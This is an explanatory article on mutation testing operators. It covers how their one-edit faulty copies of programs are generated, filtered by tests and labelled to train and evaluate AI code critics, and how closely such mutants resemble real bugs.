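# Mutation testing operators as a source of flawed code for training and testing AI code critics

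## What are mutation operators, and why would a code critic be trained on their output?

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool takes a program that seems to work, makes many copies of it with one small error in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on a faulty copy, they have a gap. The method dates from the 1970s and long mattered mainly to people who write or study tests. More recently, researchers have used the faulty copies to train language models to find mistakes in code.

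The *reference program* is the program a mutation tool starts from, which is assumed to be correct. A *mutation operator* is a fixed rule for making a small change to code, such as "replace less-than with less-than-or-equal". Applying an operator to the reference program gives a *mutant*, which is first-order if the tool made one change and higher-order if it made several. According to *Introduction to Mutation Testing*, in the manual for the tool Mull, each operator is predefined and deterministic, so the same operator at the same spot always gives the same mutant. Nobody has to invent the error, and the tool has a record of exactly where it put it. A *real fault* is a mistake that a programmer or a code-writing model made without being asked to, and it comes with no such record.

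### A worked example

The course notes *Lecture 2* introduce the method with a function that returns the smaller of two integers. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def min(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

A test for this function is a pair of inputs together with the right answer, say 1 and 2 with the answer 1. Here are three mutants:

```python
# Mutant 1: less-than becomes greater-than
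def min(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b

# Mutant 2: the condition is gone, so the function always returns b
def min(a, b):
    return b

# Mutant 3: less-than becomes less-than-or-equal
def min(a, b):
    if a <= b:
        return a
    return b
```

A test *kills* a mutant if its outcome on the mutant differs from its outcome on the reference program. A mutant that no available test kills is a *surviving* mutant. Three pairs of inputs give these results:

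| Inputs | Reference program | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 (killed) | 2 (killed) | 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 2 (killed) | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mutant 1 returns the larger number, so any test with unequal inputs kills it. Mutant 2 is wrong whenever `a` is the smaller number, but a tester who tried only 2 and 1 would miss the error. Mutant 3 differs from the reference program only when the two inputs are equal, and then it returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number. No test can kill a mutant like this, called an *equivalent* mutant, because it behaves exactly like the reference program on every input.

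Every equivalent mutant survives, but some non-equivalent mutants can survive too. If 2 and 1 are the only inputs, mutants 2 and 3 both survive, and the test results don't show that one of them is broken. Jia and Harman point out in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* that no algorithm can detect all equivalent mutants, because program equivalence is undecidable.

The row for 5 and 5 shows how a test can run the altered line and still not kill the mutant. Offutt and Untch's *Mutation 2000* lists three conditions that a test must meet to kill a mutant. Execution must reach the altered statement, the alteration must produce an error in the program's internal state, and the error must carry through to the output. For mutant 1, the test meets the first condition but fails the second, because "5 is greater than 5" and "5 is less than 5" are both false. For mutant 3,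 the test meets the second condition, because the altered comparison is true where the original is false, but it fails the third because the difference doesn't reach the output.

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, defined it for a program P and a set of test cases T as

$$ms(P,T) = \frac{|DM(P,T)|}{|M(P)| - |EM(P)|}$$

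where M(P) is the set of mutants, EM(P) the equivalent ones among them, and DM(P,T) the mutants that give a different result from P on at least one test in T. The single test with inputs 1 and 2 kills two of the three mutants of `min`. Subtracting the equivalent one gives 2/(3 − 1), a perfect score of 1. Without the subtraction the score is 2/3, and no test that anyone could add would ever raise it. For the inputs 2 and 1 alone the two figures are 1/2 and 1/3.

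### The common operators

Most operators belong to a few families, which have changed little in decades. Mothra, a 1987 toolset for Fortran programs, had 22 operators, each with a three-letter code. The table lists the main families with their Mothra codes, as given by Jia and Harman, and a one-line Python example of each.

| Family | Before | After | Mothra code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic replacement | `total = price + tax` | `total = price - tax` | AOR |
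| Relational replacement | `if age >= 18:` | `if age > 18:` | ROR |
| Conditional replacement | `if a > 0 and b > 0:` | `if a > 0 or b > 0:` | LCR |
| Constant change | `retries = 3` | `retries = 4` | CRP |
| Statement deletion | `count = count + 1` | (no line) | SDL |
| Variable replacement | `area = width * height` | `area = width * width` | SVR |

Some of the other Mothra operators apply only to Fortran, such as one that swaps the label in a GOTO statement. In `min`, mutants 1 and 3 come from relational replacement, and mutant 2 comes from statement deletion.

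All of these edits leave code that looks normal. A reader who does not know what the function is for has no particular reason to object to `age > 18`. Whether it is a fault depends on the task, so any reviewer needs to see the task as well as the code.

### Where the method came from

Richard Lipton proposed the idea in 1971, in a term paper for a class. The publication that researchers usually cite as the origin is DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, and as the title suggests, its subject was the choice of tests. Testers faced the problem that a program can pass every test they have and still be wrong. DeMillo later put it in terms of a vendor who hands software to a customer, along with test cases as evidence that it works. Ideally those test cases would be so thorough that every incorrect program failed at least one of them, but except for very simple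 programs nobody can produce such a set. DeMillo's more modest demand was that the tests should distinguish the program from a finite list of alternatives, namely the versions containing the errors the vendor was most likely to have made. The mutants are that list. (Behind the choice of small edits lie two hypotheses, that real programs are either correct or close to a correct one, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.)

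The tester first runs the tests on the original program and fixes the program if any answers are wrong. The tester then runs the tests on each mutant and writes new tests for the mutants the tests failed to detect, repeating this until the mutation score is high enough. Offutt and Untch say that, strictly speaking, this procedure measures the quality of the test cases, and any testing of the software is a side effect.

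Mutants are still used this way, now often for code that no person wrote. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one language model writes tests, and a second model receives the surviving mutants and writes more tests to kill them. The loop stops when no new mutants die. The paper calls the second model a "critic", though that word usually means something other than a model that writes tests.

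### What a critic is, and why it needs flawed code

A *critic* is usually a language model that reads a task and a piece of code and reports the faults it finds. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which was trained at OpenAI and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). It takes a question and an AI assistant's answer, and writes a critique in which each comment quotes a passage of the answer and explains what is wrong there. Some comments are *false alarms*, which describe problems that do not exist. They are hard to get rid of because a critic that makes fewer claims also tends to catch fewer of the real problems.

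OpenAI became interested in critics because of how it trained its assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers with high ratings. If the raters miss a bug, the model is rewarded for buggy code. Raters do miss bugs. Contractors in the CriticGPT study reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review, but the models still found more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. On code with errors that a model had made naturally, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time.

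Since then, the amount of code has become a second reason. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites figures from Meta, where over a year the amount of code per change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%, with most of the growth coming from AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its results should be treated with some caution, but the Meta figures are consistent with them.

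Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI critic that already checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Inside the company, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The team chose to let the model miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They reason that the benefit of a comment when it is right must outweigh the time someone spends checking it and the harm it does when it is wrong. They also worry that people will treat a clean review as a guarantee. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

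To train a code critic, raters have to know whether its reports are correct. If the critic says that a function fails on empty lists, they need to know whether it does before they can reward or penalise the report. If the critic reports nothing, either the code is fine or the critic missed a fault, and a rater who also misses the fault cannot tell which. Ordinary code makes poor training material for this reason, and also because much of it has no serious fault to find.

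McAleese and colleagues got around this by paying contractors to insert bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in review. Raters could then check critiques against a known bug. The team also trained critics on unmodified code alone, and these did far worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored that comparison, which covers only one training budget. Still, the team plausibly suggests that these critics learned from a noisier signal, because raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to go by.

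Inserting bugs by hand is laborious. Someone has to read each program, think of a bug that is not too easy to find, insert it and write it up, and at OpenAI the data collection went on for months. A mutation operator can insert a fault in a known place in a fraction of a second. It can also produce many faulty versions of the same program. According to Offutt and Untch, the number of possible mutants grows with the number of data references in the program multiplied by the number of data objects. They counted this among the main obstacles to mutation testing, because testers had to run all those mutants, but it is useful to anyone who needs more flawed code.

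Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use mutants in this way. Half of their Python functions are reference programs and half are mutants with a change at a single site. For example, one function computes the n-th term of an arithmetic progression as `a + (n - 1) * d`, and its mutant changes the 1 to a 2. The model being trained sees a specification and one version of the function, and must either say that the code is correct or say that it is buggy and give an input on which it fails. Here it could give `a = 1`, `n = 5` and `d = 2`, for which the reference program returns 9 and the mutant 7. This task is narrower than CriticGPT's because the model doesn't have to explain the bug in words. DeMillo used mutants to judge tests, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov use tests to filter mutants, keeping only those that fail a hidden test as training data. Mutants that pass every test interest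 a tester because each may point to a missing test, but they are unreliable as examples of buggy code because some of them, like the third mutant of `min`, are correct.

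## How is a mutant turned into a labelled example for a critic?

A short script can do nearly all of the work. It makes the mutant, runs the tests to confirm that something broke, and saves the place of the change along with a test that now fails. It can't explain in words why the code is wrong, so that part has to come from somewhere else. In outline, the script does this:

```
for each reference program that passes all its tests:
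    parse the program into a syntax tree
    for each operator, and each site where it could apply:
        if the operator's preconditions fail: skip the site
        edit the site and write the result back as source code
        if the mutant does not compile: discard it
        run the tests on the mutant, with a time limit
        if every test still passes: discard it
        save the task, the mutant, the operator, the line,
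            the inverse edit and the failing tests
        save the task and the reference program as "correct"
```

### From source code to a tested mutant

A *syntax tree* represents a program by its structure instead of as a string of characters. Python's `ast` module turns the condition `a < b` in `min` into roughly this:

```python
Compare(left=Name("a"), ops=[Lt()], comparators=[Name("b")])
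```

The script reverses the comparison by replacing `Lt` with `Gt`. A text search for `<` would be simpler, but it would also match `<` in comments, in strings such as `"<br>"` and in the shift operator `<<`.

The one comparison in `min` can become any of five others, and a long function may have hundreds of possible edits. A tool can try them all or draw a sample. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes LogMorph, a tool that draws edits at random, weighting them by how often each mistake appeared in students' programs.

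Preconditions rule out edits that make no sense at a given site. Deleting `return a` from `min` would leave an `if` with nothing under it, which is not valid Python, so a deletion operator has to skip that line or replace it with a placeholder. Other preconditions apply to the whole function. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that counts the conditionals, loops, comparisons, Boolean operators and exception handlers in a function. For most edits, it skips functions with a low total, such as those that only read or set a value.

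Python's `ast` module drops comments and the original formatting, so a mutant written back to source code from an edited syntax tree may look different from code that a person typed. If the reference programs don't go through the same step, a critic could learn to tell the two apart without finding any fault. Sending both through the same step solves this, and so does changing only the affected characters in the original file.

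Most rule-made mutants compile. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that 97.6% of the mutants from Major, a Java mutation tool, compiled. All of the mutants from PIT, another Java tool, did too, but PIT edits the compiled program and so produces no altered source code for a critic to read. Mutants that don't compile are usually useless, since the compiler already reports the fault. However, *Learning from Mutants* (2026) uses some to train models to write loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and that a verifier uses to prove a program correct. Some of its 26 operators produce invalid syntax on purpose, because language models also make syntax errors.

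The script then runs the tests and discards every surviving mutant, which removes the equivalent ones but also any faulty ones that the tests miss. The tests have a time limit because some mutants never finish. If an operator deletes `count = count + 1` from a loop that runs until `count` reaches 10, the loop goes on forever. Yang and colleagues discard a candidate if its tests take more than two minutes. This saves computing time, though a program that hangs is plainly faulty and could have been a good example.

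Bottman and Oblomkov started from the 974 problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with solutions and tests. After the test filter, they had 7,358 mutants from 726 of the problems, or about ten for each.

### What the label contains and what it lacks

By this point the script has the line number of the change, the operator, the inverse edit, and the failing tests with their expected and actual results. Collecting these takes no extra work, because the script needed them all to make and test the mutant. A grader can use the line number to check whether a critique points to the right place. The inverse edit is certain to work as a fix because it restores the reference program.

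The reference program also gives the right answer for inputs that are not in the tests. When a critic reports that a function fails on such an input, Bottman and Oblomkov's grader runs both the function and the reference program on it. The grader accepts the report if the reference program runs normally and the function returns a different value, raises an error or runs out of time.

A critic needs a description of the task, which a mutation tool doesn't supply. MBPP has a one-sentence description for every problem. In ordinary projects, the closest equivalent is the comment at the top of a function, which is missing or out of date for many functions.

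The label also lacks a critique. For the greater-than mutant of `min`, it records that less-than became greater-than on line 2, but a critic never sees the earlier version. A useful critique has to start from the task, which is to return the smaller number, and explain that this code returns the larger one.

### Supplying the critique

The cheapest way is to write one template for each operator and fill it in from the record. A template for relational replacement could read:

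```
Line {line}: "{mutated}" should be "{original}". For {input} the
function returns {actual}, but the correct answer is {expected}.
```

As long as the reference program is correct, the result is a working fix and a true example. But it gives no reason and uses the same wording every time, so a critic trained on thousands of such examples would get little practice in explaining anything.

Another way is to have a language model write the critique from the edit and the test output. Yang and colleagues do something close to this. For each bug, they give a model the change to the code, the source of one failing test and the output of the test run. The model then writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue, with code that reproduces the problem, at an average cost of 2.54 cents. A bug report only needs to describe what a user would notice, but a critique should also locate the fault,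 so the prompt would have to change, though the inputs could stay the same. The model may still make mistakes, but the record makes it easy to check whether the critique quotes the altered line and whether its example fails.

A model can also write the bug and the explanation together. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) describes a tool that replaces a piece of JavaScript with a placeholder and asks a model for three faulty replacements, each with a brief explanation of how the behaviour would change. Asking for explanations did not reduce the number of mutants, as the tool produced 6,712 with them and 6,305 without. However, the model explains the bug before anyone has run a test. The team examined 517 mutants that had survived the tests and judged 105 of them to be equivalent to the original code, so any explanation of how those 105 changed the program's behaviour must have been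 wrong. It seems safer to ask for the critique after the tests, when there is a failure to explain.

Bottman and Oblomkov avoid the problem by having their model give a failing input instead of an explanation. For the first round of training, they took these inputs from the failing tests, which worked for 514 of their 545 training problems. A failing input is a target that a program can check, but a programmer who receives only that input still has to find the cause.

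### A complete record

Here is a full record for the greater-than mutant of `min`, using the three tests from the worked example:

```yaml
# The critic sees only these two fields
task: Return the smaller of two integers.
code: |
  def min(a, b):
      if a > b:
          return a
      return b

# The script fills these in
verdict: faulty
operator: relational replacement (ROR)
line: 2
inverse_edit: replace "a > b" with "a < b"
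failing_tests:
  - {input: [1, 2], expected: 1, returned: 2}
  - {input: [2, 1], expected: 1, returned: 2}
passing_tests:
  - {input: [5, 5], expected: 5, returned: 5}

# A template, a model or a person adds this
critique: >
  Line 2, "if a > b": the comparison is the wrong way round, so the
  function returns the larger number. For 1 and 2 it returns 2, but
  the smaller number is 1. Use "a < b" instead.
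```

The passing test is also worth saving. If a critic claims that this function fails when the two numbers are equal, a grader can use the test with 5 and 5 to mark the claim as a false alarm.

The paired record has the same task and the reference program:

```yaml
task: Return the smaller of two integers.
code: |
  def min(a, b):
      if a < b:
          return a
      return b

verdict: correct
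failing_tests: []
critique: No faults found.
```

The two programs differ by one character, so a critic can't tell which is faulty from the topic, the length or the style. The verdict "correct" for the reference program is an assumption that the tests support but don't prove.

Without correct programs in the training data, a critic could do well by reporting a fault every time. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on faulty programs alone, and by the end it classified every correct program as buggy. In their main runs, they used equal numbers of faulty and correct programs by including one copy of each reference program for every mutant of it, which gave 11,076 examples.

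### SWE-smith, a large-scale generator

Yang and colleagues built SWE-smith to train repair agents, which are models that fix a bug given a bug report and the whole project. It is still the best-documented large-scale example of this pipeline. The team set up 128 open-source Python projects so that each could be installed and its tests run. They then produced about 50,000 bugs by several methods, keeping a candidate only if it broke at least one previously passing test.

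One of the methods uses rules. It has 13 modifications of the syntax tree:

| Group | Modifications |
|---|---|
| Expressions | Change an operator; swap operands; add or subtract 1 from a constant; drop part of a longer expression |
| Control flow | Swap the two branches of an if/else; shuffle the lines of a function |
| Removal | Delete a loop, a conditional, an assignment, or a `try` or `with` block |
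| Classes | Delete a method; remove the parent class; shuffle the methods |

The edits to expressions are much like the classic mutation operators, but several of the others are larger. A modification can also apply at several sites in the same function. With the setting at 0.5, for example, the rule that removes conditionals has an even chance of deleting each one. As a result, the rule-made bugs change a median of five lines, and many of them are probably higher-order mutants. This hardly matters for a repair agent, because undoing the whole change is always a correct fix, but it weakens the label for a critic. If a rule has shuffled the lines of a function, there may be no single line that a critique should quote. Someone making training data for a critic could avoid this by allowing only one small edit per mutant, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

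The table compares the rule-made bugs with SWE-smith's model-written ones. The yield is the share of candidates that broke a test. Yang and colleagues report the cost per candidate, and dividing it by the yield gives the cost per bug kept.

| Method | Yield | Bugs kept | Cost per candidate | Cost per bug kept | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edit | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0.00¢ | 0.00¢ | 5 |
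| Model adds a bug to a working function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 3 |
| Model writes a function again from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 24 |
| Model undoes an earlier change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 14 |

The remaining 10,092 bugs are combinations of bugs that had already passed the filter.

The rules produced about 39,000 candidates, and the filter rejected some 23,000 of them, for a yield of 40.2%. According to Yang and colleagues, candidates fail either because no test covers the change or because the change did no relevant harm. A model instructed to break the tests has a higher yield, 56.0%. The rules' low yield matters little, though, because their candidates cost nothing to generate. The whole dataset cost $1,360, including about $1,000 for generating bugs, all of which went on the model-written ones. One of the researchers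 also spent about 20 hours on manual work, mostly checking how to install each project and run its tests.

The records would need two changes before they could train a critic. Each record contains the change that caused the bug, the tests that fail, the tests that still pass and, where a model has written one, a bug report. The bug report would have to be removed from the input, because it reveals that there is a bug and what the bug does. Correct programs would also have to be added, because the dataset has none, as a repair agent always has something to repair. Neither change is difficult. Yang and colleagues compared how well repair models learned from each kind of bug, and the rule-made bugs compared well, but that is not evidence about critics.

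### More languages

SWE-smith's rules work only on Python. *SWE-Hub* (Qianfan Team, Baidu, 2026) extends the method to other languages with tree-sitter, a parser that provides a common interface to the syntax trees of many languages. Each language has a settings file with patterns for recognising functions and finding the places where each kind of bug could be inserted. Adding Java or Go requires a new settings file but no changes to the program.

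The rule-based part finds a site that matches one of the patterns, checks the preconditions against a summary of the function (whether it contains a loop, for instance), and replaces only the bytes at that site. The rest of the file stays unchanged, which avoids the formatting problem described above. The rules are close to SWE-smith's. One added rule removes the `try` from around a piece of code but keeps the code, so the program still works until it hits an error that nothing handles.

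The Qianfan Team also run each candidate in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the project that they discard afterwards. When many mutants share one copy, files left behind by one can make a test fail on the next for reasons unrelated to its mutation, and the record will then list the wrong line as the cause. Like SWE-smith, this system makes tasks for repair agents. The team also warn that trivial mutants, such as flipped comparisons, pass the test filter although a model may learn little from them.

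### Rules compared with asking a model for the bug

Rules are attractive in practice because they are cheap and give exact labels. Their low cost is a strong argument when the alternative is paying contractors, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, but a much weaker one when the alternative is a language model. Tip and colleagues spent about $3.62 to generate 6,712 mutants with a language model. At that price, 10,000 bugs would cost about $5, and at the price of SWE-smith's cheapest model-written bugs, they would cost about $70. Rules are also faster. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Major took 0.08 seconds per mutant and GPT-4o took 1.31. But both methods require running the test suite on every candidate, which the Qianfan Team say accounts for most of the computing cost.

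Exact labels are the better reason to use rules, although comparing a model-written bug with the original code also shows which lines changed. In LLMorpheus, the tool, not the model, chooses where the bug goes. The label becomes vague when the model rewrites a lot of code. If 24 lines have changed and one test fails, most of the changes may be harmless, and someone has to work out which of them caused the failure.

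Model-written bugs also need more cleaning up:

| | Major (rules) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants that compile | 97.6% | 76.4% |
| Duplicates | 0% | 7.8% |
| Equivalent mutants | 2.0% | 3.1% |

These figures come from Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. Tip and colleagues found a wider gap among mutants that survived the tests, where 20% of the model's were equivalent, compared with 1% of those from StrykerJS, a rule-based tool. Models can also add comments that point out the bug. Yang and colleagues noticed this tendency in theirs and had to forbid such comments in the prompt. A critic trained on such code could learn to read the comments instead of checking the logic.

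The main argument for using a model to write bugs is that they can be more realistic. Wang and colleagues took 851 real bugs in Java programs and made mutants of the corrected versions. They measured the share of bugs for which at least one mutant failed a test that exposes the real bug. The share was 91.1% with their own prompt and DeepSeek-V3, 66.9% with Major and 40.1% with PIT. The result depends a good deal on the method. BugFarm, an older prompting tool, reached only 58.6% with GPT-4o, which is lower than Major.

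Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used both a model and mutation rules in *VeriContest* to produce wrong answers to programming problems, which they needed for testing formal specifications. They first asked the model for five faulty versions of each solution, each with a different kind of mistake, and kept those that passed some of the tests but not all. They then added more with cargo-mutants, a rule-based tool for Rust. A training set for a critic could combine the two methods in the same way, using the model for variety and the rules for quantity.

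## Do real mistakes look like small edits to correct code?

Some real mistakes look like small edits to correct code, but most are larger. Fixes to real programs usually change several tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up code), and many add something that was missing, whereas most mutation operators swap one token for another. The assumption that real mistakes are small is called the *competent programmer hypothesis*. It matters because people will use critics trained on mutants to review code with real mistakes.

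### What "close" means

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, put the hypothesis in formal terms. Let P be a program, P\* the function it computes, f the function it should compute, and Φ a set of programs "close" to P. The hypothesis is that

$$P^* = f \quad\text{or}\quad Q^* = f \ \text{ for some } Q \in \Phi$$

If this holds, the right tests can prove that a program is correct. Suppose P gives the right answer on every test in a set D, and D distinguishes P from every program in Φ that computes a different function. If P were wrong, some program Q in Φ would be right, and so would compute a different function from P. But P and Q would both give the right answer on every test in D, so D would not distinguish them, which contradicts the assumption about D. P must therefore be correct.

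The proof depends on what Φ contains. Budd and colleagues describe two ways to choose Φ: apply rules that reflect the errors a competent programmer could have made, or include every program in the language. The second choice makes the hypothesis true for any task that the language can express, but then the tests can't be generated automatically in most languages of interest. They prove that a method for doing so would also have to decide whether P is equivalent to each program in Φ, which is impossible in those languages. If Φ contains only a few one-token edits, the tests are much easier to find, but the correct program may not be in Φ.

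The definition of competence also requires that the programmer understood the task well. The hypothesis therefore doesn't cover someone who misread the task, however careful their code is.

"Close" can refer to the text of a program or to its behaviour, and the two often disagree. This function tests for leap years:

```python
# Correct
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

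# One token changed
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 != 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# Century rule missing
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The version with one changed token is syntactically very close to the correct one, but it gives the wrong answer for 397 years out of every 400. The version without the century rule lacks 14 tokens but is semantically much closer, because it is wrong for only 3 years out of 400. Semantic distance is mainly what matters to a tester, because tests only check behaviour, but syntactic distance also matters to a critic, which has to find the fault in the text.

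### How large real fixes are

The largest study of syntactic distance is by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*. They collected the full histories of about 5,400 GitHub projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. To pick out the bug fixes, they labelled 4,800 changes by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier was 79% accurate on the rest. They then stripped out comments and formatting and compared successive versions token by token.

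A bug fix may need changes at several places in the code. The average change involved 4.2 tokens in C and Java, 4.4 in Python and 4.5 in Haskell, counting the replacement of one token with another as one. Only 19% of changes in Python, and 24% to 35% in the other languages, involved one token or less. Based on the percentages in the paper, about half of the Python fixes and a quarter of the C fixes consisted of a single change.

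The next table gives the kinds of change Gopinath and colleagues found in bug fixes, as percentages of all changes. The last row combines three of their categories.

| Change | C | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a variable with another variable | 29.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 |
| Change a constant | 4.2 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Replace a constant with a variable, or the reverse | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Negate a value | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
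| Add or remove a +1 or −1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Replace a binary operator with another | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Add, remove or replace tokens in some other way | 61.8 | 62.4 | 62.2 |

Replacing one operator with another is the textbook example of a mutation, but it is one of the two rarest kinds of change in the table. Even among fixes with a single change, it made up at most 0.65%. Of the classic mutation families, only variable replacement looks common.

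These numbers come from code that programmers had already committed. Someone who types `>` for `<` will often notice within minutes, so the mistake never enters the project's history. A critic that reads first drafts will probably encounter more slips of this kind than the table suggests.

Older and smaller studies disagree about the details. Gopinath and colleagues cite one in which 21% of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX were single-token mistakes, and another in which 64% of faults in C programs were missing constructs. In their own data, additions and removals were about equally common. They conclude that typical mutants do not represent real faults, and that the competent programmer hypothesis may not hold, at least for syntactic distance.

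### Rebuilding real bugs from mutations

Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, think this reading is too strict. They point out that a single operator can alter several tokens and that programmers often mix unrelated edits into a bug fix. They argue that a bug can still be small even if it takes a few mutations to create. So instead of counting tokens, they tried to turn fixed programs back into buggy ones by applying mutation operators repeatedly.

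The researchers used 397 bugs from five projects in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with validated fixes. The bugs involved 471 changed files. For each file, a search program looked for a short sequence of mutations that would turn the syntax tree of the fixed version into that of the buggy version. The program first used the 11 default operators of the tool PIT. The researchers then added five more, including one that deletes any method call and one that replaces any name with another valid name.

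| | Default operators | With five more |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy file rebuilt exactly | 14 (3%) | 27 (6%) |
| No progress towards the buggy file | 320 (68%) | 97 (21%) |

For the remaining files, the search partly succeeded. With the larger set, about 80% of the mutations it chose deleted method calls. In roughly 2,000 steps, it changed a comparison boundary 7 times and an arithmetic operator 3 times.

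Deletion is useful because programmers often fix a bug by adding a missing call, so removing that call brings the bug back. It is much harder to recreate a bug that was fixed by removing a method call or a block, because an operator would have to pick the right call from everything the program could call and put it in the right place. Stein and colleagues doubt that any fixed rule can do this, and suggest learning operators from a project's past bugs.

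They still conclude that the hypothesis seems to be true. The partial sequences mostly covered between 50% and 70% of the difference, so the team doubled their lengths to estimate how many mutations a complete sequence would need. They estimate that 40% of the bugs need at most 4 mutations, 60% at most 10 and 80% at most 20. Their conclusion is generous, because the estimate leaves out the files on which the search made no progress and assumes that someone could write the missing operators, and a change of ten mutations is hardly a small edit. The finding that existing operators can't recreate most real bugs is better supported, and it is the one that matters to someone making training data.

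### Looking alike and behaving alike

A mutant may behave like a real fault without resembling it in the text. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, measured both. For the text they used BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words, or here tokens. For behaviour they compared the set of tests that fail on the real bug, F(B), with the set that fail on the mutant, F(M):

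$$\text{similarity}(B,M) = \frac{|F(B) \cap F(M)|}{\sqrt{|F(B)| \times |F(M)|}}$$

Suppose two of a program's five tests expose a bug. A mutant scores 1 if it fails exactly those two tests, 1/√2 (0.71) if it fails only one of them, and 2/√10 (0.63) if it fails all five.

Their main result is that textual similarity says little about similarity of behaviour. One of their examples is a Java method that checks whether a value is null before using it. A Python version of the same situation could look like this:

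```python
# Correct
def first_word(text):
    words = text.split()
    if words:
        return words[0]
    return None

# Real fault: the programmer left out the check
def first_word(text):
    words = text.split()
    return words[0]

# Mutant: the condition is always true
def first_word(text):
    words = text.split()
    if True:
        return words[0]
    return None
```

Both faulty versions crash on a string with no words, such as an empty one, and work on all other strings. In the Java original, the mutant's BLEU score against the real fault was only 0.48, although the two behaved identically.

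The team then measured the share of real bugs in a newer version of Defects4J that had at least one mutant with a behavioural similarity of 1. The share was 65% for PIT and 76% for IBIR, a tool that reverses common bug-fix patterns. DeepMutation, which learned to write realistic bugs from some 787,000 real fixes, reached only 10%, partly because it produced far fewer mutants.

PIT's mutants matched the behaviour of 65% of the real bugs, while Stein and colleagues rebuilt only 3% of their files exactly with its default operators. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Ojdanic and colleagues switched on all of PIT's operators, more than 120. The 65% figure also depends on the tests. If only one test exposes a real bug, any mutant that fails just that test counts as a perfect match, even if its fault is in another part of the program.

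The 65% is encouraging for testers, though a separate literature studies whether tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. It is less reassuring for critics. A critic that learns to flag `if True:` has learned to spot code that looks odd. The code in `first_word` looks normal, so to find its real fault the critic must consider a string with no words.

### When the programmer is a language model

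Much of the code that critics now read comes from language models, which make some of the same mistakes as people and some of their own. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and found that 83% of them reported functional bugs, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. We can't infer from this what share of the bugs are functional. Most of the studies concern models that are now old, and the mix of bugs has probably changed.

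*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) summarises several classifications of faults in model-written code, including misinterpretations, missing corner cases, wrong attributes, erroneous assumptions and hallucinated objects. Some faults are simple bugs in a single statement. These can be statistically as natural as their fixes, so a critic can't rely on unusual-looking code to find them.

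*Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs from the histories of real projects, includes faults that spread beyond one function. Its categories include missing business rules, such as an absent permission check, and settings or context lost between functions. The table sorts the main types by whether a mutation operator could produce them.

| Fault | Example | Can an operator imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
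| Slip in one expression | Two arguments in the wrong order | Yes |
| Missing case | A function that checks whether dictionary keys are lower-case crashes on a number | Sometimes, by deleting the code for that case |
| Misread requirement | A lease gives amounts in dollars, but the program treats them as Ether | Rarely |
| Invented interface | A call to a library function that does not exist | Only crudely, by changing a name |
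| Context lost between functions | A user's setting never reaches the code that needs it | Sometimes, by dropping an argument |

The lower-case check and the lease are real examples from the survey by Gao and colleagues. They also describe a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers judged how hard such bugs are to handle. Respondents found most kinds easy to spot, especially with an editor that checks code as people type, but they found misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases hard to diagnose. Invented functions are among the easy kinds because running the code usually exposes them, so they are a less serious gap in a critic's training than misread requirements.

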